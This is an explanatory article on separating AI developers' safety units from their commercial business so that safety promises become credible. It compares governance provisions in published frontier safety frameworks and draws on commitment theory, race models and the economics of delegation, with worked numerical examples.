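# Separating safety units from commercial operations in AI developers as a way to make safety commitments credible

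## What it means to separate a safety unit from the business

Companies that build the most capable AI models promise to test them for dangerous abilities and to hold back those that are too dangerous. The managers who make this promise also run the business that earns money from selling the models. One proposed remedy is to separate the safety unit from the business. The unit judges each model by written rules, and its staff's jobs, pay and budget do not depend on the managers who want to sell the model.

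Suppose a developer plans to release a finished model on Thursday, and a rival launched a comparable one on Monday. After testing, the safety team cannot rule out that the new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and it wants two more weeks. Whether the developer waits depends a good deal on who makes the decision and who can dismiss that person.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, pointed out that at the time the chief executive also chose the group's members, after consulting the board, and that the framework did not protect them from removal.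 Members who had doubts about a model therefore worked for the person most likely to want it released quickly.

### Terms

A safety unit is any person or group that judges whether a model meets a developer's safety rules. Certification is the unit's formal finding that a model meets stated rules, and the developer may not take a given step, such as a public release, without it. Even an expert recommendation is not certification if the chief executive can reject it.

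Structural separation is an arrangement in which at least one of the safety unit's appointments, pay, budget or reporting line does not depend on those who run the commercial business. Separation can be partial, as when a unit has its own reporting line but still has to ask the business for money every year. A commitment device is an arrangement made now that penalizes or prevents breaking a promise later, such as handing over one's car keys before drinking at a party. Advocates hope that structural separation will work as a commitment device by removing the business's control over release decisions before the pressure to release arises.

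Developers usually publish the rules in a safety framework, a document that sets danger thresholds for their models and the safeguards each threshold triggers. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, calls these promises "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it delays release or further development until it does. For example, if a model could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer might have to ensure that even a determined user reliably fails to get the advice and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model.

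It matters who interprets a developer's test results because no test can settle mechanically whether a model has crossed a threshold. The decisive experiment would mean asking novices to build and release a real weapon, which nobody can do. Developers run easier tests and infer the rest, and a model that looks harmless in testing may prove more capable with different prompts or tools. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a finding on whether a model has crossed a threshold reflects in part "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". xAI (2026) uses similar words for its own final decision, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. That leaves room for an honest assessor to lean towards the answer their boss would like.

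A board of directors has ultimate legal authority over a company, including the power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the board. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is one. This legal form does not by itself separate safety work from sales, because the same directors still oversee both.

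### Degrees of separation

Arrangements differ mainly in who appoints the safety unit, who receives its findings and who can remove its members. They range from a team that reports to the people building the model to a body outside the company.

The weakest arrangement is a safety team inside the research or product line. Meta now comes close to it. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the risk assessments and writes the safety reports. The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director, must provide enough staff, money and computing power for the work, and approves deployment. (One passage would let the Director approve a model alone, but a later one requires the Chief AI Officer's approval.) The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also heads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which built the company's Muse Spark model, according to Bloomberg's *Meta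 Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). The same person therefore leads the group that builds the models and approves their deployment. Meta does have other checks, including a company-wide risk review before launches and an internal governance function that periodically reviews risk management, but the framework gives neither the final decision on a frontier model.

When safety assessors report to the chief executive separately from the people who build the models, the head of research can no longer dismiss them. The chief executive, who is responsible for revenue as well as safety, still can. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this arrangement, and the Frontier AI Governance Board at G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, has roughly the same one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the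 board's members as the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the heads of responsible AI and technology risk, and the General Counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them runs a product.

Microsoft is harder to place but probably belongs at the same level. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on a release. Internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to bring in outside evaluators, and the whole process is subject to internal audit and board oversight. But Microsoft does not name the officers or state whether they also have commercial duties.

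A unit with a line to the board can report its findings without going through the chief executive. In a strong version, the chief executive could not remove the unit's members without the board's consent. Caputo proposes units of this kind, "independent within the lab." Among developers, partial examples are easier to find than full ones. In the May 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic promised a way for staff complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the framework, to reach board members. This channel was for complaints, however, and the officer still made decisions on models jointly with the chief executive.

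A board committee gives directors a say over the decision. OpenAI has had one, the Safety and Security Committee, since 2024, although its initial members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Naver, a South Korean internet company, assigns final decisions to its board or the board's risk management committee. Google's AGI Futures Council includes senior managers as well as directors of the parent company, Alphabet, but it does not clear models for release. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the council's role as offering perspectives and recommendations on long-term questions.

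A separate legal entity can also hold rights over the company, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does. The Trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic. Unlike members of a board committee, the members of such an entity need not be directors or be chosen by the company's shareholders.

An outside certifier would be the furthest removed from the business. The developer would not control it and would need its certification before releasing a model. None of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues studied has committed to one. G42 promises a yearly external audit of its compliance with its framework, and Anthropic promised a roughly yearly review that covered procedure but not whether the safety judgements were right. These audits can embarrass a company that has cut corners, but the company does not have to pass them before it releases a model.

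Google DeepMind and xAI have published too little for outsiders to judge with confidence how far they separate safety from the business. According to Google, a Launch Review forum approves Google DeepMind's model releases, but the company's report does not list the forum's members. The governance section of the *Frontier Safety Framework* is three sentences long and does not identify the person or body that decides; elsewhere the document refers to an "appropriate governance function". According to the *Responsibility & Safety* page on Google DeepMind's website, the chief operating officer and the vice president for responsibility chair one review council, and a co-founder, Shane Legg, leads another on the safety of artificial general intelligence. All three are company executives, and the framework does not state a role for either council. The governance section published by xAI, the developer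 of Grok, is a single short paragraph about internal structures and legal and compliance reviews. xAI also mentions "risk owners", staff responsible for particular risks, but does not indicate who they are or who makes the final decision.

### How common separation is

The most detailed count comes from Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management. They scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not address it, 25% if it covers it partly and with little detail, 75% if it covers it well, and 100% if it could hardly do better. Firm promises ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored the governance criteria, another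 scored the rest, and two more reviewed everything for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The governance scores are listed below, with three of the criteria most directly relevant to separation.

| Developer | Governance overall | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% | 10% or less | 25% |
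| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 25% | 10% or less | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Amazon | 21% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Naver | 18% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Cohere | 7% | 25% | 10% or less | 0% |

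No developer does well in all three columns. Only OpenAI and Naver score above 25% for a board risk committee, and both are among the seven developers that score 0% for internal audit, which checks whether a company's controls work as described. Anthropic has the clearest example of a risk officer, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether that officer was there to make decisions or to challenge them.

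A developer that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would score 75%, against a median of 20%, the widest such gap in the evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers may need to adopt existing practices more than invent new ones, because risk committees and audit departments have existed for decades in banking and other industries. This seems right for the committees and departments, but it is less clear that a smaller developer's provisions would last at a company with the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues note that a company with less capable models may face less pressure to act on its framework, which makes it easier to publish an ambitious one. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

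The larger limit is that the scores are based on published text. A developer may have stronger internal checks than it describes, or ignore the ones it does describe. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of such results. The scores also do not measure quality. OpenAI's 90% reflects the board's written power to reverse decisions, and would be the same if the board never used that power.

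Several of the documents have changed since the evaluators scored them. Meta replaced its framework on 8 April 2026, the day it launched Muse Spark, and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the new one as more rigorous. The new framework names responsible people, which the old one mostly did not, so Meta would probably now score above zero for a risk officer. But that officer answers to the head of the lab, so a higher score would not mean more separation. Microsoft's change log for February 2026 lists new risk categories and review schedules but no change in who decides. In the same month, Anthropic issued a third version of its framework, with a long public explanation, and dropped its promise to pause on its own if necessary.

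Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about governance. Version 2.0, from February 2025, named three councils with a role in governance. Version 3.0 replaced them with the unnamed "governance function", and version 3.1, from April 2026, added the three-sentence section without restoring the names. xAI had already weakened its text between February and August 2025, when it removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. It issued another version in December to comply with a new Californian law (xAI, 2025), and the June 2026 version followed.

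That law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May partly to meet the same requirement, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as its main rulebook. The fines make breaking a written promise more expensive than when Stelling and colleagues began scoring. They may also encourage developers to be vague, since a developer that never names who makes a decision does not violate its framework by letting someone else make it.

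## How handing over a decision can make a promise credible

A developer can sincerely promise to hold back a dangerous model and still have good reason to release it a year later. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. Outsiders who see the problem will doubt the promise from the start, so a developer that wants them to believe it may do better by giving the decision to someone else. This reasoning comes from work on bargaining and monetary policy.

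### Why people doubt sincere promises

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a negotiator can gain by giving up options. Suppose a seller knows that a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The seller has no reason to believe the buyer's claim that $16,000 is the limit. But if the buyer has made an enforceable bet with a third party, and loses $5,000 by paying more than $16,000, any higher price would cost the buyer more than the house is worth to them. The seller's best choice is then to accept $16,000.

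Promises work in a similar way. Schelling pointed out that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. It is a privilege because few people would lend money to a company they could not take to court. A kidnapper and a hostage may have no similar way to make a promise credible. The kidnapper might like to let the hostage go, and the hostage would gladly promise not to talk to the police. But a freed hostage has little reason to keep quiet, so the kidnapper is afraid to release them.

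Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found the same difficulty in government policy. A government that doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain might announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once the houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost. People foresee this and build, and the government then protects them. Similarly, the prospect of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it. A government that decided each case afresh would never grant a patent, and inventors who knew this would have less reason to invent.

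Kydland and Prescott stressed that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen. They can be well informed, look far ahead and share the public's goals. In the simplest version of the argument, there are two periods, and what people do in the first depends on what they expect the government to do in the second. The best plan therefore takes account of how second-period policy affects first-period choices. But people have already made those choices by the second period, so a government that picks the best policy at that point ignores this effect. Its policy matches the best plan only if expectations did not affect the early choices, or if those choices did not affect welfare.

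In this literature, discretion means choosing whatever looks best at the time. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) describes it as the kind of rule that gives no guarantees about future behaviour. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) compares it with a binding rule. The 1983 paper defines society's loss in each period as (a/2)x² − b(x − y), where x is actual inflation, y is the inflation people expected, and a and b are positive. The first term is the harm from inflation itself, and the second is the benefit, such as lower unemployment, from inflation above what people expected.

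A government that takes expectations as given will choose x = b/a. People work this out and expect b/a, so there is no surprise and no benefit, only a cost of b²/2a. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, the cost would be zero. The best result of all, a gain of b²/2a, goes to a government that people trust to keep inflation at zero and that then inflates anyway. Because that option stays open, people do not believe in zero inflation, and society gets the worst of the three outcomes. (Fear of losing its reputation can hold the government back part of the way.)

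AI developers are in a similar position to this government. Customers sign contracts, researchers accept jobs and legislators decide whether to regulate the industry before anyone knows what the next model can do. They base those decisions partly on what they expect the developer to do with a dangerous model. By the time the model is ready, the contracts are signed and the researchers hired, so the developer has less reason to hold it back.

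### Giving the decision to someone with different aims

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that a government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. This can work even without a binding rule. In Barro and Gordon's formula, a banker who gave inflation twice the usual weight would choose b/2a, half the rate the government would choose. People who know the banker's preferences expect that lower rate without having to trust a promise, because it is the rate the banker will want to choose.

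However, when a large supply shock hits, such as a sudden rise in oil prices, this banker does less to protect jobs than the public would like, and employment swings more widely. Rogoff showed that the ideal banker therefore gives inflation a large but finite weight.

Few central banks were independent when Rogoff's earlier work appeared, but most now are to some degree. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, Rogoff (2021) says that any realistic model will contain a trade-off between credibility and flexibility. For example, Milton Friedman proposed writing a fixed growth rate for the money supply into the US constitution. This would have been a mistake, because changes in payment systems that he did not foresee later made the demand for money extremely unstable. Danger thresholds for AI models could also go out of date, probably faster.

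Economists have looked for ways to keep some flexibility. One is an escape clause, which lets the central bank depart from its rule after a shock above a specified size. *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* describes another, from Lohmann (1992), in which the government can overrule the banker at some loss to itself. The banker then responds proportionately more strongly to large shocks than to small ones. Kydland and Prescott preferred rules that were slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for instance, that Congress could pass monetary rules that take effect only two years later.

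### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A developer can earn 10 by launching a risky model. The expected harm is 15, but only 4 of it falls on the developer, for example through lawsuits, and other people bear the remaining 11. The developer therefore gains 6 on balance by launching. If people trusted the developer not to launch such models, it would gain 8 from bigger contracts, easier hiring and friendlier regulators.

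| What happens | Value of trust | Net gain from launch | Developer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders trust the developer, and it launches anyway | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Outsiders trust the developer, and it holds back | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Outsiders do not trust the developer, and it launches | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The developer would rather be trusted and hold back (8) than launch without trust (6). But once it has the trust, launching brings it 6 more. Outsiders can predict this, so they withhold their trust, and the developer ends up with 6. The example assumes that outsiders cannot take back their trust after a launch. If they could take back all of it, the developer would no longer be tempted to launch.

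Now suppose the developer hands the decision to a safety unit that counts all of the harm. For the unit, launching is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so it refuses. Outsiders can predict this, so they trust the developer, and the developer gets 8, which is 2 more than if it had kept the decision.

The unit refuses as long as it counts more than two thirds of the harm, or 10 of the 15, whereas the developer counts about a quarter. It therefore does not need an unusual dislike of risk. In Rogoff's example, a central banker with exactly the public's preferences would still be tempted to inflate, so he needs one with a bias against inflation. Here the temptation comes from harm that falls on other people, so the unit only needs to count that harm in full. Giving harm too much weight would lead the unit to block models whose benefits exceed their harm. For example, a unit that counted harm double would block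 a model that earns 10 and has an expected harm of 6, because it would calculate a loss of 2 instead of the actual net gain of 4.

Even an unbiased unit can block a safe model by mistake. Suppose the developer also has a safe model worth 10, and the unit blocks it with probability q, for an expected loss of 10q. Handing over the decision then benefits the developer only if 8 − 10q is greater than 6, so q has to be below 0.2. If trust were worth 7 instead of 8, the limit would be 0.1. If it were worth less than 6, the developer would lose by delegating even to a unit that made no mistakes.

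Society might accept more errors than the developer would. If we ignore trust and use the developer's earnings to measure everyone's benefit from a model, blocking the risky launch saves 5, which outweighs the expected loss from blocking the safe one as long as the error rate q is below 0.5. With an error rate between 0.2 and 0.5, the developer would keep the decision even though society would be better off if it delegated. So developers will probably delegate too rarely if they do so only when it benefits them.

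### What the arrangement depends on

A real safety unit works like the one in the example only if its aims differ from those of the business. Schelling illustrates this with a car accident, after which an insurance company can threaten to sue more effectively than a private motorist because it has to protect its reputation in later cases and so is more likely to go through with it. Members of a safety unit who hold company shares, or expect to lose their jobs for refusing a launch, may count only the 4 that the business counts.

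The unit also needs the power to refuse. If it can only advise, the business still decides, and the total of 14 is still possible. An advisory body such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would therefore not by itself change the example's outcome. A business can benefit from being unable to make a decision. Banks fit time locks to their vaults partly because robbers gain little by threatening a clerk who cannot open the door.

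Outsiders have to be able to see the rules and check whether the unit follows them. Otherwise the developer gives up flexibility and gets no trust in return. Schelling gave an example from the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had seen these ideas at work in foreign-aid negotiations. In 1950 the plan's administrators announced that they would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. The announcement was not very believable because they had not fixed the base amounts, which would depend on judgement, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether a country had received a bonus or a penalty.

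Safety frameworks that leave the final finding to holistic judgement have a similar weakness. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that any departure from them is obvious. Schelling went further, suggesting that a threat may have to apply to something less important but easier to see, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. A developer could likewise promise not to release a model until an outside laboratory has finished a named set of tests. This rule is cruder than "do not release dangerous models", but outsiders could tell whether the developer had kept it.

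Handing a decision to a safety unit doesn't make a promise credible if the business can easily take the decision back. In Schelling's house sale, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Referees of Rogoff's 1985 paper similarly objected that a government could remove a central bank's independence whenever it liked. Rogoff answers that some friction in removing it may be enough.

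### Commitment and signalling

A developer might also set up a safety unit to signal that its managers care about safety. Signalling shows what the managers are like now, whereas commitment changes what they or their successors will do later.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) draws a similar distinction for states. It examines how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not trample them if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. The country could try to convey that it would not want to trample them, or it could change its options so that it would have no incentive to do so or would be unable to. The paper calls actions that make trampling difficult or impossible "foreclosure guarantees". Costly signals can serve either purpose, because they can both convey information and alter incentives.

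A signal is informative only if it is harder for a careless developer to send than for a careful one. Hiring fifty safety researchers costs both about the same, so it reveals little. Publishing every test result is probably more revealing, since a careless developer has more to hide. But even a perfect signal would not help the developer in the worked example, which outsiders doubt because they already know it counts only 4 of the 15 in harm. A signal is useful to a developer that counts all 15 but that outsiders have misjudged.

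Even then, the information can go out of date. A careful chief executive may leave, or the board may appoint a more aggressive one after a bad year. A separate unit with a veto would remain, provided the new chief executive could not easily remove it.

Granting a safety unit a veto can both constrain managers and reveal something about their intentions, because managers who never expect to launch a dangerous model give up little by granting one. A unit without a veto constrains managers much less, and its main value to outsiders may be as a signal.

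### When rivals are free to launch

The developer in the example has no competitors. Suppose instead that a rival takes business worth L from it when it holds back. Handing over the decision is then worthwhile only if 8 − 10q − L is greater than 6, so L must be less than 2 even if the unit makes no mistakes. Making this commitment alone therefore makes most sense when the trust comes from people who care about the developer's own conduct, such as a hospital choosing a supplier, and when a delay would lose few customers. Committing alone is usually not worthwhile in a race where the first to launch takes most of the market.

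How much harm a refusal prevents also depends on rivals. If another developer is going to release an equally dangerous model anyway, refusing may prevent much less than 15. Once it prevents less than 10, a unit that weighs consequences would approve the launch too, and only a unit with a fixed rule would still refuse. Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to pause unilaterally is about this kind of problem.

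Researchers often model such races as repeated games. In the version that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) takes from Domingos and Han, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 and unsafe development by 1.5. Each company earns 1.0 in a round if both are safe and 2.0 if both are unsafe. If only one is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6. A company earns more in every round by being unsafe, whatever the other does, and the only drawback is a private risk that builds up over the race. A company that bound itself to be safe would fall steadily behind an unsafe rival unless its promise changed the rival's behavior.

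Schelling analysed a game in which both sides would gain from mutual restraint, but each would gain more by cheating. If one side can make a binding promise to show restraint whenever the other does, the other can safely go first.

There is some evidence that people approach races in this conditional way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to their rival's previous move and to the state of the race. The paper also looks for equilibria in a simplified model of the game, meaning combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. When the maximum private risk was 90%, the only equilibrium was conditional safety. At low and intermediate levels of risk, players in equilibrium were unsafe throughout. So a willingness to reciprocate may not be enough to make companies act safely when they face little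 risk themselves.

Rival firms can also hold back without any promise if they fear the same catastrophe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose a speed from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, advances at a fixed rate between those speeds. The key variable is how far the leading firm is ahead of this threshold. The model is relevant to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's September 2026 proposal to slow AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Firms that slow down purely out of self-interest do not need a safety unit to make them do it, although each might still want assurance that the other will not suddenly speed up.

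### A model of voluntary safety pledges

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what happens when competitors can choose whether to make a safety pledge. Two teams race for a large prize, which they share if they tie. In each round, a team either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves s times as fast. The teams also split a smaller market benefit each round in proportion to their speed. With probability p, a disaster wipes out everything a team gained by skipping precautions.

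Suppose the prize is much larger than the benefits along the way. If both teams are safe, each gets half the prize. If both are unsafe, they finish s times as fast, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the two teams together if s(1 − p) is less than 1.

What teams learn to do, however, depends on how they fare against both kinds of rival. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and it again gets there faster, with the same risk of losing the prize. Safety has the advantage only if 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, a much harder condition to meet.

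With s at 1.5, the value Han and colleagues use in their main calculations, unsafe development is better for both teams when the risk of disaster is below about 33%. Above about 78%, teams learn to be safe even without sanctions. Between those levels, both teams would be better off if both were safe, but without sanctions most teams become unsafe.

Han and colleagues then let teams offer a pledge before the race, which takes effect only if both sides agree. If a team breaks the pledge, either its rival or an outside institution can slow it down, though a rival that does this also loses some speed. Teams that never pledged face no sanction. The study followed a population of 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well. Some keep their pledges, some pledge and cheat, and others refuse to pledge and race openly. The researchers compared this arrangement with one that punishes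 every unsafe team, whether or not it had pledged.

| Risk of disaster | No sanctions | Sanctions on all unsafe teams | Sanctions only on broken pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Mostly unsafe, which is better for both teams | Too much caution if punishment is cheap and effective | Mostly unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Mostly unsafe, although safety would be better | Often still unsafe if punishment is inefficient | Less unsafe behaviour, but some cheats if punishment is inefficient |
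| Above 78% | Mostly safe | Mostly safe | Mostly safe |

Pledges help in the middle range of risk partly because they show which teams refuse to pledge. Teams that are willing to pledge can then race against those rivals instead of letting them win the prize. The results were similar when an institution imposed the penalty. Halving that penalty reduced unnecessary caution at low risk, but also reduced the improvement in the middle range.

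A penalty backs every pledge in the model, so the results do not directly show what a pledge without one would achieve. But cheats appear when punishing slows the punisher as much as it slows the team that broke its pledge, which suggests that there would be more cheats if there were no penalty at all. A safety unit with a veto could in principle replace the penalty, because it would stop its own company from breaking the pledge. The rival would still need some way to see that the veto was real.

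The model gives less support for a company binding itself alone, because pledges in the model are mutual and most teams that are willing to pledge skip precautions when the other side refuses. Han and colleagues also tried a variant in which some teams stay safe even without an agreement. Safety outcomes were similar, but the teams that punish cheats still skipped precautions against rivals that would not pledge.

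A larger limitation is that a disaster in the model harms only the reckless team. When Han and colleagues describe unsafe development as collectively better at low risk, they count only the effects on the teams in the race. In the worked example above, 11 of the 15 units of harm fell on other people. Counting such harm would shrink the range in which unsafe development is acceptable and make it harder to justify not punishing teams on the grounds that they never pledged.

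Han and colleagues also point out that a race to develop a vaccine would work differently. A vaccine maker needs the authorities' approval before it can collect its prize, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually deploy without approval.

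## Why a company can take the decision back

The worked example assumed that a developer could not take back release decisions once it had handed them to a safety unit. Safety units inside companies rarely have that protection, since the managers who set one up can usually overrule it, bypass it or close it. Economists who study firms and central banks have long disagreed about how credible a promise to leave such a unit alone is.

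### Promises between headquarters and a division

In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) took up the old puzzle of why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. Suppose a manufacturer buys its supplier and promises to let it run as before, stepping in only when doing so brings a net gain. If it kept that promise, the merged firm would never do worse than the two separate firms and would sometimes do better, so every merger would be worthwhile.

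Williamson argues that neither side can rely on the other's promises. The supplier's new owner controls the accounts and can shift profits to itself, for instance by changing the prices its divisions charge each other. It can also pretend that circumstances justify stepping in. The supplier's managers may neglect machines they no longer own, and the neglect is discovered late and is hard to prove. A developer's executives would be making a similar promise if they agreed to overrule the safety unit only when it had clearly made a mistake, because they would also decide what counted as a mistake.

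Honest owners do not fully solve the problem. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, pointed out that if it is very hard to prove that no manipulation has occurred, a division's managers will go on suspecting it whatever the owners promise. A merger also changes who gets promoted. An independent supplier tends to promote people who argue its case well against the buyer, but the merged firm probably favors conciliators. The firm could bar the division's managers from jobs at head office, but they might not believe the rule would last, and it could cause resentment. A safety researcher who hopes to run a bigger department has much the same reason to avoid fights with product managers.

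Two separate firms can take a dispute to court, but Williamson argues that for disputes inside a firm, the firm is "its own final court of ultimate appeal". He calls the law's hands-off approach to these internal disputes forbearance. A safety unit is normally part of the same legal person as the sales department, so it cannot sue the company for ignoring its findings. Courts do hear claims that directors breached their duties or that an employer punished a whistleblower, but those claims do not usually restore the unit's decision.

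### Decisions on loan

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that bosses only lend decision rights to their subordinates. A boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so only the top of the firm has formal authority. The boss can still delegate informally by routinely accepting subordinates' decisions, as long as keeping up this habit is worth more to the boss than overturning today's decision. On this account, a firm that wants to give a decision away permanently has to sell or spin off the activity.

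*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate both investigate possible projects. If the boss learns what each project is worth, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate learns this, she approves his proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority when the boss knows little and their interests are not too far apart.

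A safety unit without a veto can have real authority in the same way. Its testers know what the AI system can do and the chief executive doesn't, so the chief executive usually accepts their recommendation. This influence is weakest when a lot of money is at stake, because the chief executive then has more reason to investigate personally or ask another team. Urgency has the opposite effect in the model, because a boss with little time is more likely to approve whatever proposal she receives. A rushed launch therefore helps whichever team writes the proposal, whether that is the safety unit or the product team.

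Unlike Baker and colleagues, Aghion and Tirole accept that a contract, a corporate charter or the law can give someone an irrevocable right to make a particular decision. Shareholders, for example, elect directors and vote on mergers but cannot decide most other matters themselves. Aghion and Tirole's account seems to describe boards better. Baker and colleagues' idea of a loan fits most safety teams, which exist because an executive created them.

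Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without asking first and the boss can reverse the decision with some difficulty. If that difficulty outweighs a small gain but not a large one, she will reverse the decision only when she stands to gain a lot. Voters treat presidents somewhat like this, since impeachment is possible but too difficult to use for everyday disagreements. A boss with many subordinates might similarly build a reputation for overruling them only in important matters. This works well for most jobs, but it is nearly the opposite of what outsiders need from a safety unit, because few matters are more important to a developer than the release of its most valuable model.

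### Whether delegation only moves the problem

Governments that appoint independent central bankers face the same objection. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argues that contracts between a government and its central bank "merely relocate" the temptation to break a promise. A government that cannot resist inflating the currency may not be able to resist changing the contract either. Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, asks why a government that can make delegation credible would not use the same means to make the policy itself credible. One could ask the same of a developer, since a board that can bind itself not to dissolve the safety unit can presumably bind itself not to release dangerous models.

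Perino reports that Jensen (1997) found delegation has no effect unless overriding the delegate is worse for the delegator than breaking a promise directly. Some safety units could well meet this condition, because dismissing a named officer is a visible event, whereas executives can reinterpret a vague promise in a private meeting. But an advisory group that the chief executive can reshuffle at will probably adds little credibility.

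Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, is more pessimistic than McCallum. In his models, a government that wants to inflate will choose a contract under which the central bank does what the government would have done anyway, rather than the ideal contract. Making the contract costly to change helps only if the government is infinitely averse to changing it. This second result does not carry over to the worked example, where launching brings a fixed gain of 6 and any larger cost is enough. The first might, because a developer that already expects to want to launch has reason to design a unit that will approve it.

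Perino defends delegation for cases in which nobody knows the best policy in advance. In his model, a government promises to pay a firm for completing a project. Writing the promise into law costs the government c, and undoing it costs c again, so the government keeps the promise only if the payment is no more than c. A bureaucrat who sets the payment gets the same legal protection. If everyone knows what the project is worth, the bureaucrat adds nothing and McCallum is right. If its value is uncertain, the bureaucrat can pay less for a poor project, which a fixed law cannot do. Commitment then wastes less money, so the government spends more on it.

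AI developers are closer to the uncertain case, because they cannot write a rule for every capability and test result that may arise. A unit that uses judgement makes firm commitment less wasteful. However, Perino assumes that the bureaucrat is immune to the government's temptation, and the government still gives something up to make the commitment.

Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) reply to McCallum that political institutions can make renegotiating a delegation slower or less rewarding, or prevent it. They give the European Central Bank as an example. Perino cites two other studies in which delegation works better when several parties with different interests can each block a change. Few companies have similar constraints, and in many a bare majority of the board can rewrite an internal policy at a single meeting.

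McCallum also argued that a central bank can resist temptation even when nothing prevents it from giving in. The same is true of a chief executive, but outsiders may still withhold their trust because they cannot know what the chief executive intends.

### How large the override cost has to be

An override is any act by which those in charge of the business set aside, bypass, replace or dissolve the safety unit. The override cost is what they lose as a result, whether in money, legal trouble, staff or reputation. In the worked example, a trusted developer has 8 and can add 6 by launching the risky model. If the override cost is 7, the developer will not override the unit. Outsiders can predict this, so they trust the developer and it keeps the 8.

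If an override costs only 4, the developer still gains 2 by launching. Outsiders can predict this, so they withhold their trust. The developer then launches for 6, pays the 4 and ends up with 2. It would have had 6 without a safety unit. So separation binds only if the override cost exceeds 6, and a developer that spends less than that on separation may be worse off than one that spends nothing.

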